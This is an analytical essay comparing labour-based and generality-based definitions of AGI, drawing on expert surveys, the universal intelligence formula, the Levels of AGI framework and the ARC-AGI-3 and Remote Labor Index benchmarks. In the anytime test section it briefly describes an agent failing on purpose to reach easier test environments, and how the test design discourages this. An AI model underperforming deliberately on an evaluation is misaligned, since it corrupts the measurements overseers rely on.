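A single system that could do 90% of tasks would also meet the collective version of the milestone, so a consistent forecast cannot put the single system earlier, and the medians do not. At 90% of tasks, the median forecast for a single system is seven and a half years later than for the collective version. At 99%, the medians are identical, but the combined curves differ by about six years (50.4 against 56.5).

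The effect of generality was modest compared with the respondents' uncertainty. For many narrow systems doing 90% of tasks, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within 10 years and a 90% chance within 50. Raising the share of tasks from 90% to 99% had a much larger effect than generality, doubling the expected wait for the narrow systems.

That doubling contrasts with the 2019 survey, in which one group was asked about "more than 90%" and another about "every task", and the two groups gave nearly the same date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed each person all the versions, with the narrow and broad questions for each percentage on one page, so respondents could see what had changed and adjust their answers. The layout may also have encouraged some of them to invent a difference because the researchers seemed to expect one.

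Generality may matter less at 99% because respondents thought that no collection of narrow programs could do the last few tasks, so almost nothing short of a general system would reach that level. In that case, the labour-based and generality-based ideas of advanced AI would describe nearly the same systems near full coverage, but different ones below it. The survey did not ask for reasons, so this is only a guess.

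### The 2026 panel

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes the 2023 survey as still the most recent large expert survey in early 2026. Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The panel answered a round of questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters completed both this round and the first one in 2025.

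The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI in terms of labour. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert forecast that AGI would arrive in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

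These dates are close to the 2023 survey's date of 2047, but the definitions differ. Leaving out physical work and allowing a higher cost should make the milestone easier to reach, while requiring AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional should make it harder.

The 2026 dates are also conditional. Panellists first gave the probability that the milestone would happen before 2100, with a median of 80%, and then forecast when it would happen, assuming it did so before then. The median expert's conditional forecast was a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. For someone with exactly these views, the overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That would happen between 2050 and 2065, so the comparable unconditional date is later than the headline date of 2050.

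Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI existed, not when it would exist. The question can therefore be scored, but it is easy to misread. A writer who posts as titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misunderstood an earlier, long and complicated question about what the panel would say. The LEAP team changed the wording in its document but maintained that its main findings stood. Some panellists in 2026 may likewise have given their own date for AGI, without allowing for the time needed to persuade their colleagues.

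### Why occupations come out later than tasks

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. One explanation they suggest is that respondents read "occupation" as a question about adoption. Both questions included an instruction to think about feasibility instead, but the word "occupation" may bring to mind employers, unions and licensing boards. This misreading is certainly possible, because Sarma and colleagues make it in their review when they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. But language models wrote most of the review's first draft, so it is weak evidence of how AI researchers read the question.

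The answers about individual jobs are evidence against adoption as the main cause. Respondents forecast the automation of four specific occupations before they were asked about all occupations. In 2016 they expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027 and retail salespeople by 2031. Trucking has many obstacles to adoption, including safety law and the cost of replacing fleets. If respondents had been adding decades for such obstacles, they should have added some to their forecast for truck drivers.

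In 2016, respondents forecast that the job of AI researcher would be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had taken their first degree. Oddly, this is decades later than their forecast for "every task", which presumably includes all the tasks of an AI researcher. It also makes it unlikely that the gap between the task and job forecasts arose because respondents remembered physical work only when they thought about jobs. They expected surgery, which needs very skilled hands, to be automated by 2053, long before AI research, which is done mostly at a desk.

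These answers fit the idea that people find it easier to imagine a machine doing a task than a whole job. A researcher asked about "every task" may picture a long list of separate exercises, like the benchmarks used to test AI models. When asked about the job of an AI researcher, the same person may think of choosing a problem, noticing that a result looks wrong, and arguing with a co-author about what to try next. In 2023, when respondents named an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Many apparently thought of jobs close to their own because they knew the difficulties of those jobs best.

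The order of the questions may have strengthened this effect. People who forecast full automation had just considered four jobs and tried to think of one that would be especially hard to automate, so they could not consistently give full automation an earlier date than that job. People who forecast HLMI had no such prompt. However, the search for a hard job cannot explain the late date forecast for automating AI researchers' work, because respondents gave that date before the search. Asking half of the respondents about all occupations without any examples first would test the order effect directly.

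Another difference is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This assumption would need to have a very large effect to explain the gap. Among respondents who in 2023 gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median was a 50% chance that every task could be automated within 40 years, but a 10% chance that every occupation could be within 50. Even if the two groups agreed about everything else and thought that a major disruption would rule out automation, they would have to consider such a disruption about 80% likely to bring 50% down to 10%.

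Some answers were careless. In 2023, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, although the chance that something will have happened by a given year cannot fall as the year gets later. Fewer than 8% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. In 2016, the combined forecast of those who had studied in Asia even put the automation of all occupations (104 years) slightly before the automation of AI researchers (109 years). But carelessness alone should scatter the answers to both questions, so it does not explain why the occupation date was later in all three surveys. People who have barely considered a question are probably easier to sway with examples, though.

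### Unstable answers to coherent questions

Respondents also gave very different answers to a single definition when the format of the answer changed. In 2023, those who named years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The gap between forecasts for the two definitions therefore does not prove that one of them is incoherent. The answers vary because people think of different things when they read the question.

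The ten-jobs machine shows that the share of tasks a machine can do may differ from the share of jobs it can do when it does most of the work, but at 100% there is little room for a difference. Deciding which task to do next might be part of an occupation without being one of its tasks, though a strict reader would count it as a task too. Either way, machines seem unlikely to need another 69 years to master it, and the respondents gave no sign of thinking they would.

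Adamczewski treats the two questions as framings of one question and pools the answers, which gives a median of 2073. He has a good practical reason to do so, since six of the seven papers he found that cited either 2023 date gave only the task date. Their readers would not know that a similar question had produced a date 69 years later. He grants that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", but points out that Grace and colleagues already pool the answers from the two formats.

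Still, if respondents understood the questions differently, 2073 is not a forecast for either one, so it is safer to quote both dates with their wording. Keeping the wording fixed makes forecasts more useful for tracking opinion, but the size of a change still depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for every task moved 13 years closer, while the date for every occupation moved 48 years closer.

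## Generality-based definitions: intelligence as the range of problems a system can handle

Generality-based definitions leave out paid work and measure a system by the range of problems it can handle. Using one avoids the choice between tasks and occupations, which moved the survey forecasts by decades, but requires deciding which problems count and how well a system must handle them. The most ambitious proposal counts every problem that a computer could present.

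### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence by psychologists had in common. In all of them, an individual interacts with its surroundings, succeeds or fails at something, and has to learn because it cannot know everything about those surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. They saw no serious conflict with Goertzel's definition of intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments.

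Legg and Hutter made this precise with a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins in each round, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually learns to change its guess. Nobody tells the agent the rules. Like animal trainers, Legg and Hutter use rewards because they cannot assume the agent understands language.

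An agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any such history.
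- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen general-purpose computer, the "reference machine". Mathematicians call this length Kolmogorov complexity.
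- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights have to be unequal because E is infinite, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give the most weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward this preference. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. We consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

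### Three environments and two agents

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist performs perfectly in the simplest environment and scores zero in the others. A generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
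| B | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The generalist wins narrowly, although it is not the best at everything. It would have lost if it had earned 0.57 in each environment, because the specialist's one success is in the most heavily weighted environment. A specialist that had mastered only environment C would have scored 0.125.

Real specialists tend to be more like the last one, because the problems that people build machines for take many bits to describe. Even if chess could be described in 100 bits, which is surely far too few, it would add less than 10⁻³⁰ to a perfect player's score. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a basic learning program that records which actions led to rewards after each observation. Nine times out of ten it repeats the action that has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. They conclude that this program has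 more universal intelligence than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

The ten definitions Legg and Hutter started from were about people, but their formula doesn't refer to humans, so nobody has to choose a typical worker or decide which jobs matter. They describe the measure as "in no way anthropocentric". They suspect that humans might not score especially well against some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. They also wanted to avoid a relative scale like IQ, which compares a person with a population, because the population of machines changes all the time and some machines could be many orders of magnitude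 better than others. The top of their scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because choosing its actions requires knowing K.

### Weights that nobody can calculate

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence either, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. A shorter candidate program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will finish.

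Legg and Hutter reply that they have offered a definition, not a test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one with no pattern at all. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but if we defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. They argue that it is better to keep the strong definition and improve the tests. This is a good defence of the concept, but it does not help anyone decide whether one particular machine is more general than another.

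The dependence on a reference machine is more troubling because it affects the concept itself. On a different machine, the shortest programs for environments B and C might each be one bit longer, which would reduce their weights to 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist would still score 0.5, but the generalist would fall to about 0.41 and rank below the specialist, even though neither agent had changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem and concede that nobody had found an elegant solution. They reply partly that the choice of machine has a limited effect. One general-purpose computer can imitate another if it has a translation program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest descriptions by at most the length of that program. A few extra bits hardly matter to the length of a very complex environment's description, but they can change the weights greatly. A translation program of only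 20 bits could shrink a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter also suggest allowing only simple reference machines, and expect that switching between these would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. That is plausible for an agent that does well almost everywhere, because it has few failures that could count for more under new weights. But it helps less in comparing agents with large and different weaknesses, which is the comparison people usually want to make.

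Other critics accept the general idea but object to giving simpler environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Mathematically, the weights cannot all be equal because the set of environments is infinite, but the simplest environment need not have the largest weight. Legg and Hutter also cite the uneven weights to explain why the "no free lunch" theorem, a result about averages over equally weighted problems, does not apply to their measure.

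Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, calculate that roughly 16 environments with a complexity of four bits or less would have about 95% of the total weight, leaving 5% for all the others, "where more interesting things might happen". A genius who was bad at very simple things would therefore score poorly. One proposed remedy is to exclude every environment below some minimum complexity. They reply that it is unclear where to set the minimum, and that a tester needs simple environments to measure agents of low ability.

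### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to turn the definition into an "anytime" test, which could measure an agent of any speed or ability and which the tester could stop at any moment.

They first replace K with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. It combines the length of an environment's program with the logarithm of the longest time the program takes to respond, over a limited number of turns. They also exclude environments in which the agent's actions stop making any difference to its rewards, since these cannot separate good agents from bad ones. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and each environment is balanced so that an agent acting at random averages zero in the long run. The test then works as follows:

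1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time limit to one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment near that level that the agent has not met before.
3. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward.
4. Raise the complexity level if the reward was positive and lower it if the reward was negative. An agent at level 8 that averages 0.5 moves up to level 10, and one that averages −0.5 drops to level 6.
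5. Make the time limit half as long again, and return to the second step.

When the tester stops, the agent's score is the mean of all the recorded rewards. The rule about repeats prevents an agent from memorising an environment it has already seen. The size of each adjustment discourages an agent from failing on purpose to get back to easy environments, because to drop far in difficulty it has to collect large negative rewards, which count towards its score.

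One of their sample environments is a nine-by-nine grid on which two objects, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns. The agent can move in four directions or stay still. Its reward rises as it gets closer to Good and falls as it gets closer to Evil, but it isn't told this. In the simplest version, Good always moves left and Evil always moves right. An agent that wanders until it gets a high reward, and then keeps moving left, stays with Good and earns close to the maximum. Longer patterns make the environment harder to learn.

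The test is practical, unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, but its score mixes intelligence with speed. The time limit approaches one second only after 34 rounds. Those rounds take about two seconds in total, so a person has no time to act in most of them and scores zero on nearly all. If the tester stopped after four minutes, about three-quarters of the rounds would have been too short for a person to achieve anything. A fast program would not have this handicap. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider speed relevant to intelligence, but they also offer a version that counts turns instead of time. They recommend using both, since an agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the other is probably intelligent but slow.

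The choice of reference machine still affects which environments the test contains, although it matters less as the test gets longer and the sample grows. Randomly generated environments are also very unlikely to contain other intelligent beings, which is a serious omission if much of human intelligence is social. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite experiments in which young children and chimpanzees had similar skills with physical objects but the children were better at dealing with others, and they suggest adding agents of similar ability to the environments. In September 2026 the AGI Society still listed the anytime test among the proposed tests of general intelligence.

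### "Levels of AGI": breadth and performance as separate axes

A specialist and a generalist can get the same score. In the example with three environments, the specialist scored 0.5 for perfect results in one of them. A generalist that earned four-sevenths in each would also score 0.5. Someone deciding whether to call a system "general" needs to distinguish these two agents, and the score alone is not enough to do so.

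Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, sort AI systems on a grid they call "Levels of AGI". One axis is generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. The other is performance, how high that standard is. All eight authors, including Legg, worked at Google DeepMind. The examples in the table are theirs and date from 2023 and early 2024, when they put no system above the first level of general AI.

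| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
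| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so it may do much better on some of them. The language models of September 2023 were "Competent" at short essays and simple programming, but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics. The ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not required. A system must be able to learn new skills, however, because nobody can prepare it in advance for every possible use.

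Several older definitions fit on this grid. Morris and colleagues match Legg's own description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, with "Competent AGI". They match the labour-based definition in OpenAI's charter with "Virtuoso AGI". A labour-based definition can therefore be placed on a scale of breadth and performance, provided that the tasks include the work in question.

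Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it, so an AGI need not think or understand as people do, or be conscious. Legg and Hutter took the same position in answering the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. They said they would not care how such a machine worked if it could succeed in a huge range of environments.

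Morris and colleagues also judge systems by their potential rather than their deployment, just as most labour-based definitions are based on feasibility rather than adoption. This distinction can be hard to apply. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert", but add that it may be only "Competent" in practice because most people cannot write the prompts that get the best results from it. They also want tests to approximate performance in deployment, so testers still have to decide which users' prompts to base a rating on.

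The main levels on the performance axis are percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Legg and Hutter rejected this kind of relative scale in 2007. Its appeal is presumably practical, since "better than 90% of skilled adults" is easy to understand and nobody can calculate Υ. But the scale can't rank machines that outperform everyone. Morris and colleagues put the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish together at level 5, which doesn't show which of them is stronger. The human standard also isn't fixed to a particular date, so a machine could drop a level just because people had improved.

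### Which tasks make a system general?

The generality axis has only two positions, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. This seems a clear improvement, because a system that plays every board game is much broader than Deep Blue, but calling it "general" would be an exaggeration.

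Adding more degrees would not settle which tasks to count. Morris and colleagues leave that question open, and also ask what proportion of the tasks a system must master and whether any are compulsory. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. They propose a "living benchmark" that testers would keep extending with new tasks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out the risk of leaving the set of tasks open. Performance is only as general as the tasks tested, and whoever claims to have built an AGI usually chooses those tasks and can add or remove some afterwards. A living benchmark reduces this risk if independent testers add the new tasks, but it also keeps changing the standard for AGI. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by including every computable task, but nobody can calculate the resulting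 measure.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds the complaint that "Levels of AGI" emphasises performance over adaptation. It argues that no system with finite resources could perform well at every task, and that a tester would have to check an ever-growing list. This is partly unfair, because Morris and colleagues require only most tasks and treat learning new skills as essential. But their rating still comes from a count of tasks done well, with learning as just one kind of task. Two systems could get the same level even if one needed years of preparation and the other learned everything in an afternoon.

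Later proposals have used human abilities to specify the generality axis. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides cognition into ten domains taken from a theory of human abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on "Levels of AGI", likewise starts with a classification of the human cognitive abilities an AGI should match. These lists make breadth much easier to test. They also make humans the standard both for which abilities count and for how well a system must perform.

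### General but weak

A definition that separates breadth from performance can count a machine as general even if it doesn't perform very well. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) described the language models of the time this way, and Agüera y Arcas still holds that AGI arrived with language models.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that a system is narrow if it can do only tasks that engineers chose in advance, however many there are. A user can give a language model a new task by describing it in the prompt, and the model needs no further training. In one of their examples, the user defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some. "North" and "south" would be a correct answer. The two considered this ability especially important because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to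 anything that a person can describe. They also pointed to the range of topics, kinds of task, media and languages that the models covered. Large models could translate between pairs of languages for which they had seen no example translations.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented court cases, made mistakes in simple arithmetic, and passed law exams without being fit to practise law, but they did not think these flaws counted against generality. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was far slower, less reliable and harder to use than modern computers.

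Comparing language models to general-purpose computers is helpful but too favorable to the models. A general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so its weaknesses mostly mean that users wait longer. A language model that gets a sum wrong may get it wrong again, however much time it has. We can say exactly what makes a computer general-purpose, but we have no comparable proof that a particular language model can handle any task someone describes to it.

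Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar. Musser notes that human minds work differently, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. This is evidence against language being the source of generality in people, but not necessarily in machines trained almost entirely on text.

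Others agreed that the models were broad but denied that breadth was enough. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet perform well enough, and they placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's kind of AGI at level 1, "Emerging". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose definition of AGI requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, rejected Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim outright. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), he treated it as another premature announcement in a field with a long history of them. The disagreement is partly about the models, but largely about whether reliability belongs in the definition.

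Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how the models acquire their abilities. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer the simplest question. Legg and Hutter would reject his point about computing power. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. His point about reading is closer to their view that intelligence is the ability to learn quickly. But their formula scores an agent as it is when the test begins, so it would not penalise a language model for having read the internet beforehand.

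The argument from weakness has become somewhat less persuasive since 2023. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics have argued in *Nature* that today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Unlike the 2023 essay's claim, theirs can be plausible without a low standard of performance.

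Breadth still depends partly on performance, because nobody can count the tasks a system "can do" without setting a minimum standard. A program that printed random words would, in a sense, attempt every task anyone typed in. Even Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models were *competent* at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, put into words and score. Suppose a model beats an unskilled person at nine tasks out of ten, the median skilled adult at four, and the top tenth of skilled adults at one. The model is general if the standard is an unskilled person but narrow if it is the top tenth of skilled adults, so two people could accept all of these results and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

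## Cases where the two kinds of definition disagree

Two people can agree on how well a machine must perform and still disagree about whether it is advanced AI, because one counts the jobs it can do and the other counts the kinds of problem it can solve. Most machines score low on both counts, so the definitions agree. They disagree about a few unusual machines, some imaginary and some that companies released as products in 2026.

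### A thousand specialists

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler published a model of future AI called "comprehensive AI services", in which many separate systems, each for its own class of tasks, together provide more or less everything people want from AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined "transformative" AI broadly enough to cover such a future. They call AI transformative once it replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, whether one system does this or thousands do.

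Suppose a thousand programs could together do every job, with one drafting contracts, another reading X-rays and another driving buses. If they were cheap enough, they would meet most labour-based definitions, including Nilsson's, although he hoped for a single educable system. The exception is Müller and Bostrom's definition, which describes one machine. The singular wording may be unintentional, since Bostrom accepts that human-level performance need not require general intelligence.

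Whether the fleet is general depends partly on what counts as the system. Each program alone is narrow. But if a dispatcher passes every request to the right program, Legg and Hutter would treat the whole fleet as one agent, because their definition ignores how an agent works inside. That agent would score poorly, because a thousand jobs are a tiny part of all computable environments, and complicated jobs carry almost no weight. Morris and colleagues might find that the fleet performs well on most cognitive tasks, but they also require a system to learn new skills, and the fleet cannot learn a job beyond its original thousand.

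A fleet of specialist programs could also include one that writes new specialists on request. A customer describes a task that nobody has automated, and a week later receives a working program. The fleet can now take on problems its makers never planned for, and it seems arbitrary to deny that it is general merely because its other members are narrow. We don't call a city narrow because most of its residents specialise. Whether the fleet can extend its own range without engineers therefore matters much more than how many systems it contains.

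Few AI researchers seem to have thought that a fleet of narrow systems was possible but a single general system was not. Of the 164 people who completed the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, six answered "never" for narrow systems doing 90% of paid tasks and eight for one broad system. At 99% of tasks, fifteen people answered "never" for both. The median respondent also thought that AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks, which is about a fifth of the way to complete automation on a labour-based scale, even though almost every AI system at the time was narrow.

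### A learner too expensive to hire

A machine might be able to learn any job, but so slowly or expensively that nobody would employ it. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for cost, so this machine could score as highly as a cheap one, but a slow learner would do badly on Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's timed test. Labour-based definitions can also disagree with each other about this machine, just as sharply as they can with generality-based ones. Grace and colleagues require machines to be cheaper than human workers, the Forecasting Research Institute allows up to five times the cost of human labour, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention cost.

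Something like this machine, which costs more than human workers, already exists for at least one unusual kind of work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test how AI handles unfamiliar environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one run of Astra through part of the set cost $17,332. The whole set has 135 games, so the run cost at least $128 a game. ARC Prize had paid members of the public $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or at most about $18 a game.

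With the same setup, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the typical person who completed the level. It learned from less experience than people did, but cost at least seven times as much. If playing unfamiliar games were a profession, this run would exceed the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit, even though Astra played better than most of the people who tried. ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a player's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents a game at electricity prices. That is a fair way to compare brains with chips, but an employer has to pay a person's wages.

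A general learner that is too expensive to employ could still lead to full automation indirectly. A single copy might design cheap, narrow programs that together do all the jobs.

### Good at problems nobody pays for

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once proposed testing whether a machine could go into an average American home and make coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that some definitions of AGI have since included this test. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen takes some generality, but hardly anyone does it for a living. Morris and colleagues want tests to include tasks that people value for non-economic reasons, even when these are harder to measure.

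A robot that could cope with any kitchen could probably do some paid work too, as a cleaner or a home help. A clearer case would be a program that masters every game in ARC-AGI-3 and nearly every simple environment in Legg and Hutter's set, such as their biased coins, but cannot understand an email. Its universal intelligence would be high, because simple environments have the most weight, but it could do almost none of the tasks in O*NET. Morris and colleagues would agree with the economists here, since the program could not do most cognitive tasks.

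Under a definition based on human jobs, a machine's status could also change while the machine stayed the same. ARC Prize paid testers to play unfamiliar games for 90 minutes. If companies started hiring millions of people to do this, a program that could play the games would do more "economically valuable work" under OpenAI's charter without having learned anything new.

Such a lopsided program may never exist, because whatever lets it work out the rules of a strange game might also let it work out the accounting software at a new office. Only evidence about real systems can show whether these abilities go together.

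### When machines take the old jobs

Pocket calculators replaced people who did sums for a living. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) points out that those people could retrain for other work, but calculators could not do that work.

A jobs test has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an economy has 100 occupations and a fleet of narrow machines can do 90 of them. Employers stop hiring people for 60 of the 90, so those 60 drop off the list, and people move into 30 new occupations that the fleet cannot do. The fleet can now do 30 of the 70 occupations on the list, so its score has fallen from 90% to 43% although no machine has got worse. A machine that started with the same 90 jobs but could learn 27 of the new ones would score 81%.

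Nilsson's phrase "jobs ordinarily performed by humans" gives an absurd result if we update the list of jobs each year. Once machines do a job everywhere, humans no longer ordinarily perform it, so it leaves the list. If machines took every job they could do, only jobs they couldn't do would remain, and they would score zero just before full automation. Keeping the list fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids this, but then a fleet of machines that cannot learn anything new can keep its high score forever.

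Mazeika and colleagues expect AI to differ from the calculator. They argue that a system able to automate all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of humans' general cognitive skills, and could therefore automate new jobs as they arise. The argument depends mostly on the phrase "without overfitting". A system overfits when it learns the particular items in a test instead of the ability the test is meant to measure, and the thousand specialists are an extreme example. Doing well on a jobs test is good evidence of generality only if the testers can rule out that the system was prepared separately for each job.

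### Does either definition imply the other?

As people usually word them, the two kinds of definition can disagree. A group of specialized systems can do every job on a fixed list without being general. A general learner can also be too weak or too expensive to do most jobs, or lack the body that many jobs require.

Stricter versions of the two definitions partly imply each other. If a system outperforms nearly all skilled adults at every cognitive task, and those tasks include all paid desk work, then by definition it can do that work, though this doesn't establish what it would cost or whether it could do manual labour. Conversely, machines that could do every job, including jobs not yet invented, would have to be able to learn. Either a single machine or the whole collection would then be general, but only across problems that people pay to solve.

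Gruetzemacher and colleagues assumed a closer connection. They asked when narrow systems would do half of all paid tasks, but not when a single broad system would, because they could not imagine one that could do only half. That assumption was natural in 2018 but looks doubtful today, because broad systems exist and people have tried to give them work.

### Strange games and freelance projects

Each kind of definition has a rough counterpart among current benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with unfamiliar environments, and the Remote Labor Index tests whether a system can do paid work.

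*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in ARC-AGI-3 the system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of the actions it may take. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment, guess what the shapes are and what counts as winning, and revise its guesses. The score compares the number of actions it needs on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. To reach 100%, it must complete every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the data on people come from 458 participants.

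The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, most of which Mazeika and colleagues bought from professionals on the platform Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, the input files, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare the machine's work with the professional's. The machine's work passes if a majority judge that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The headline score is the share of projects that pass.

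The Remote Labor Index figures below come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. For the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score comes from ARC Prize and Fable's from Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The middle column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not list the setup, though Astra's entry matches the model's score on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

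| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, listed result | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.95% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.72% | 41.3% |

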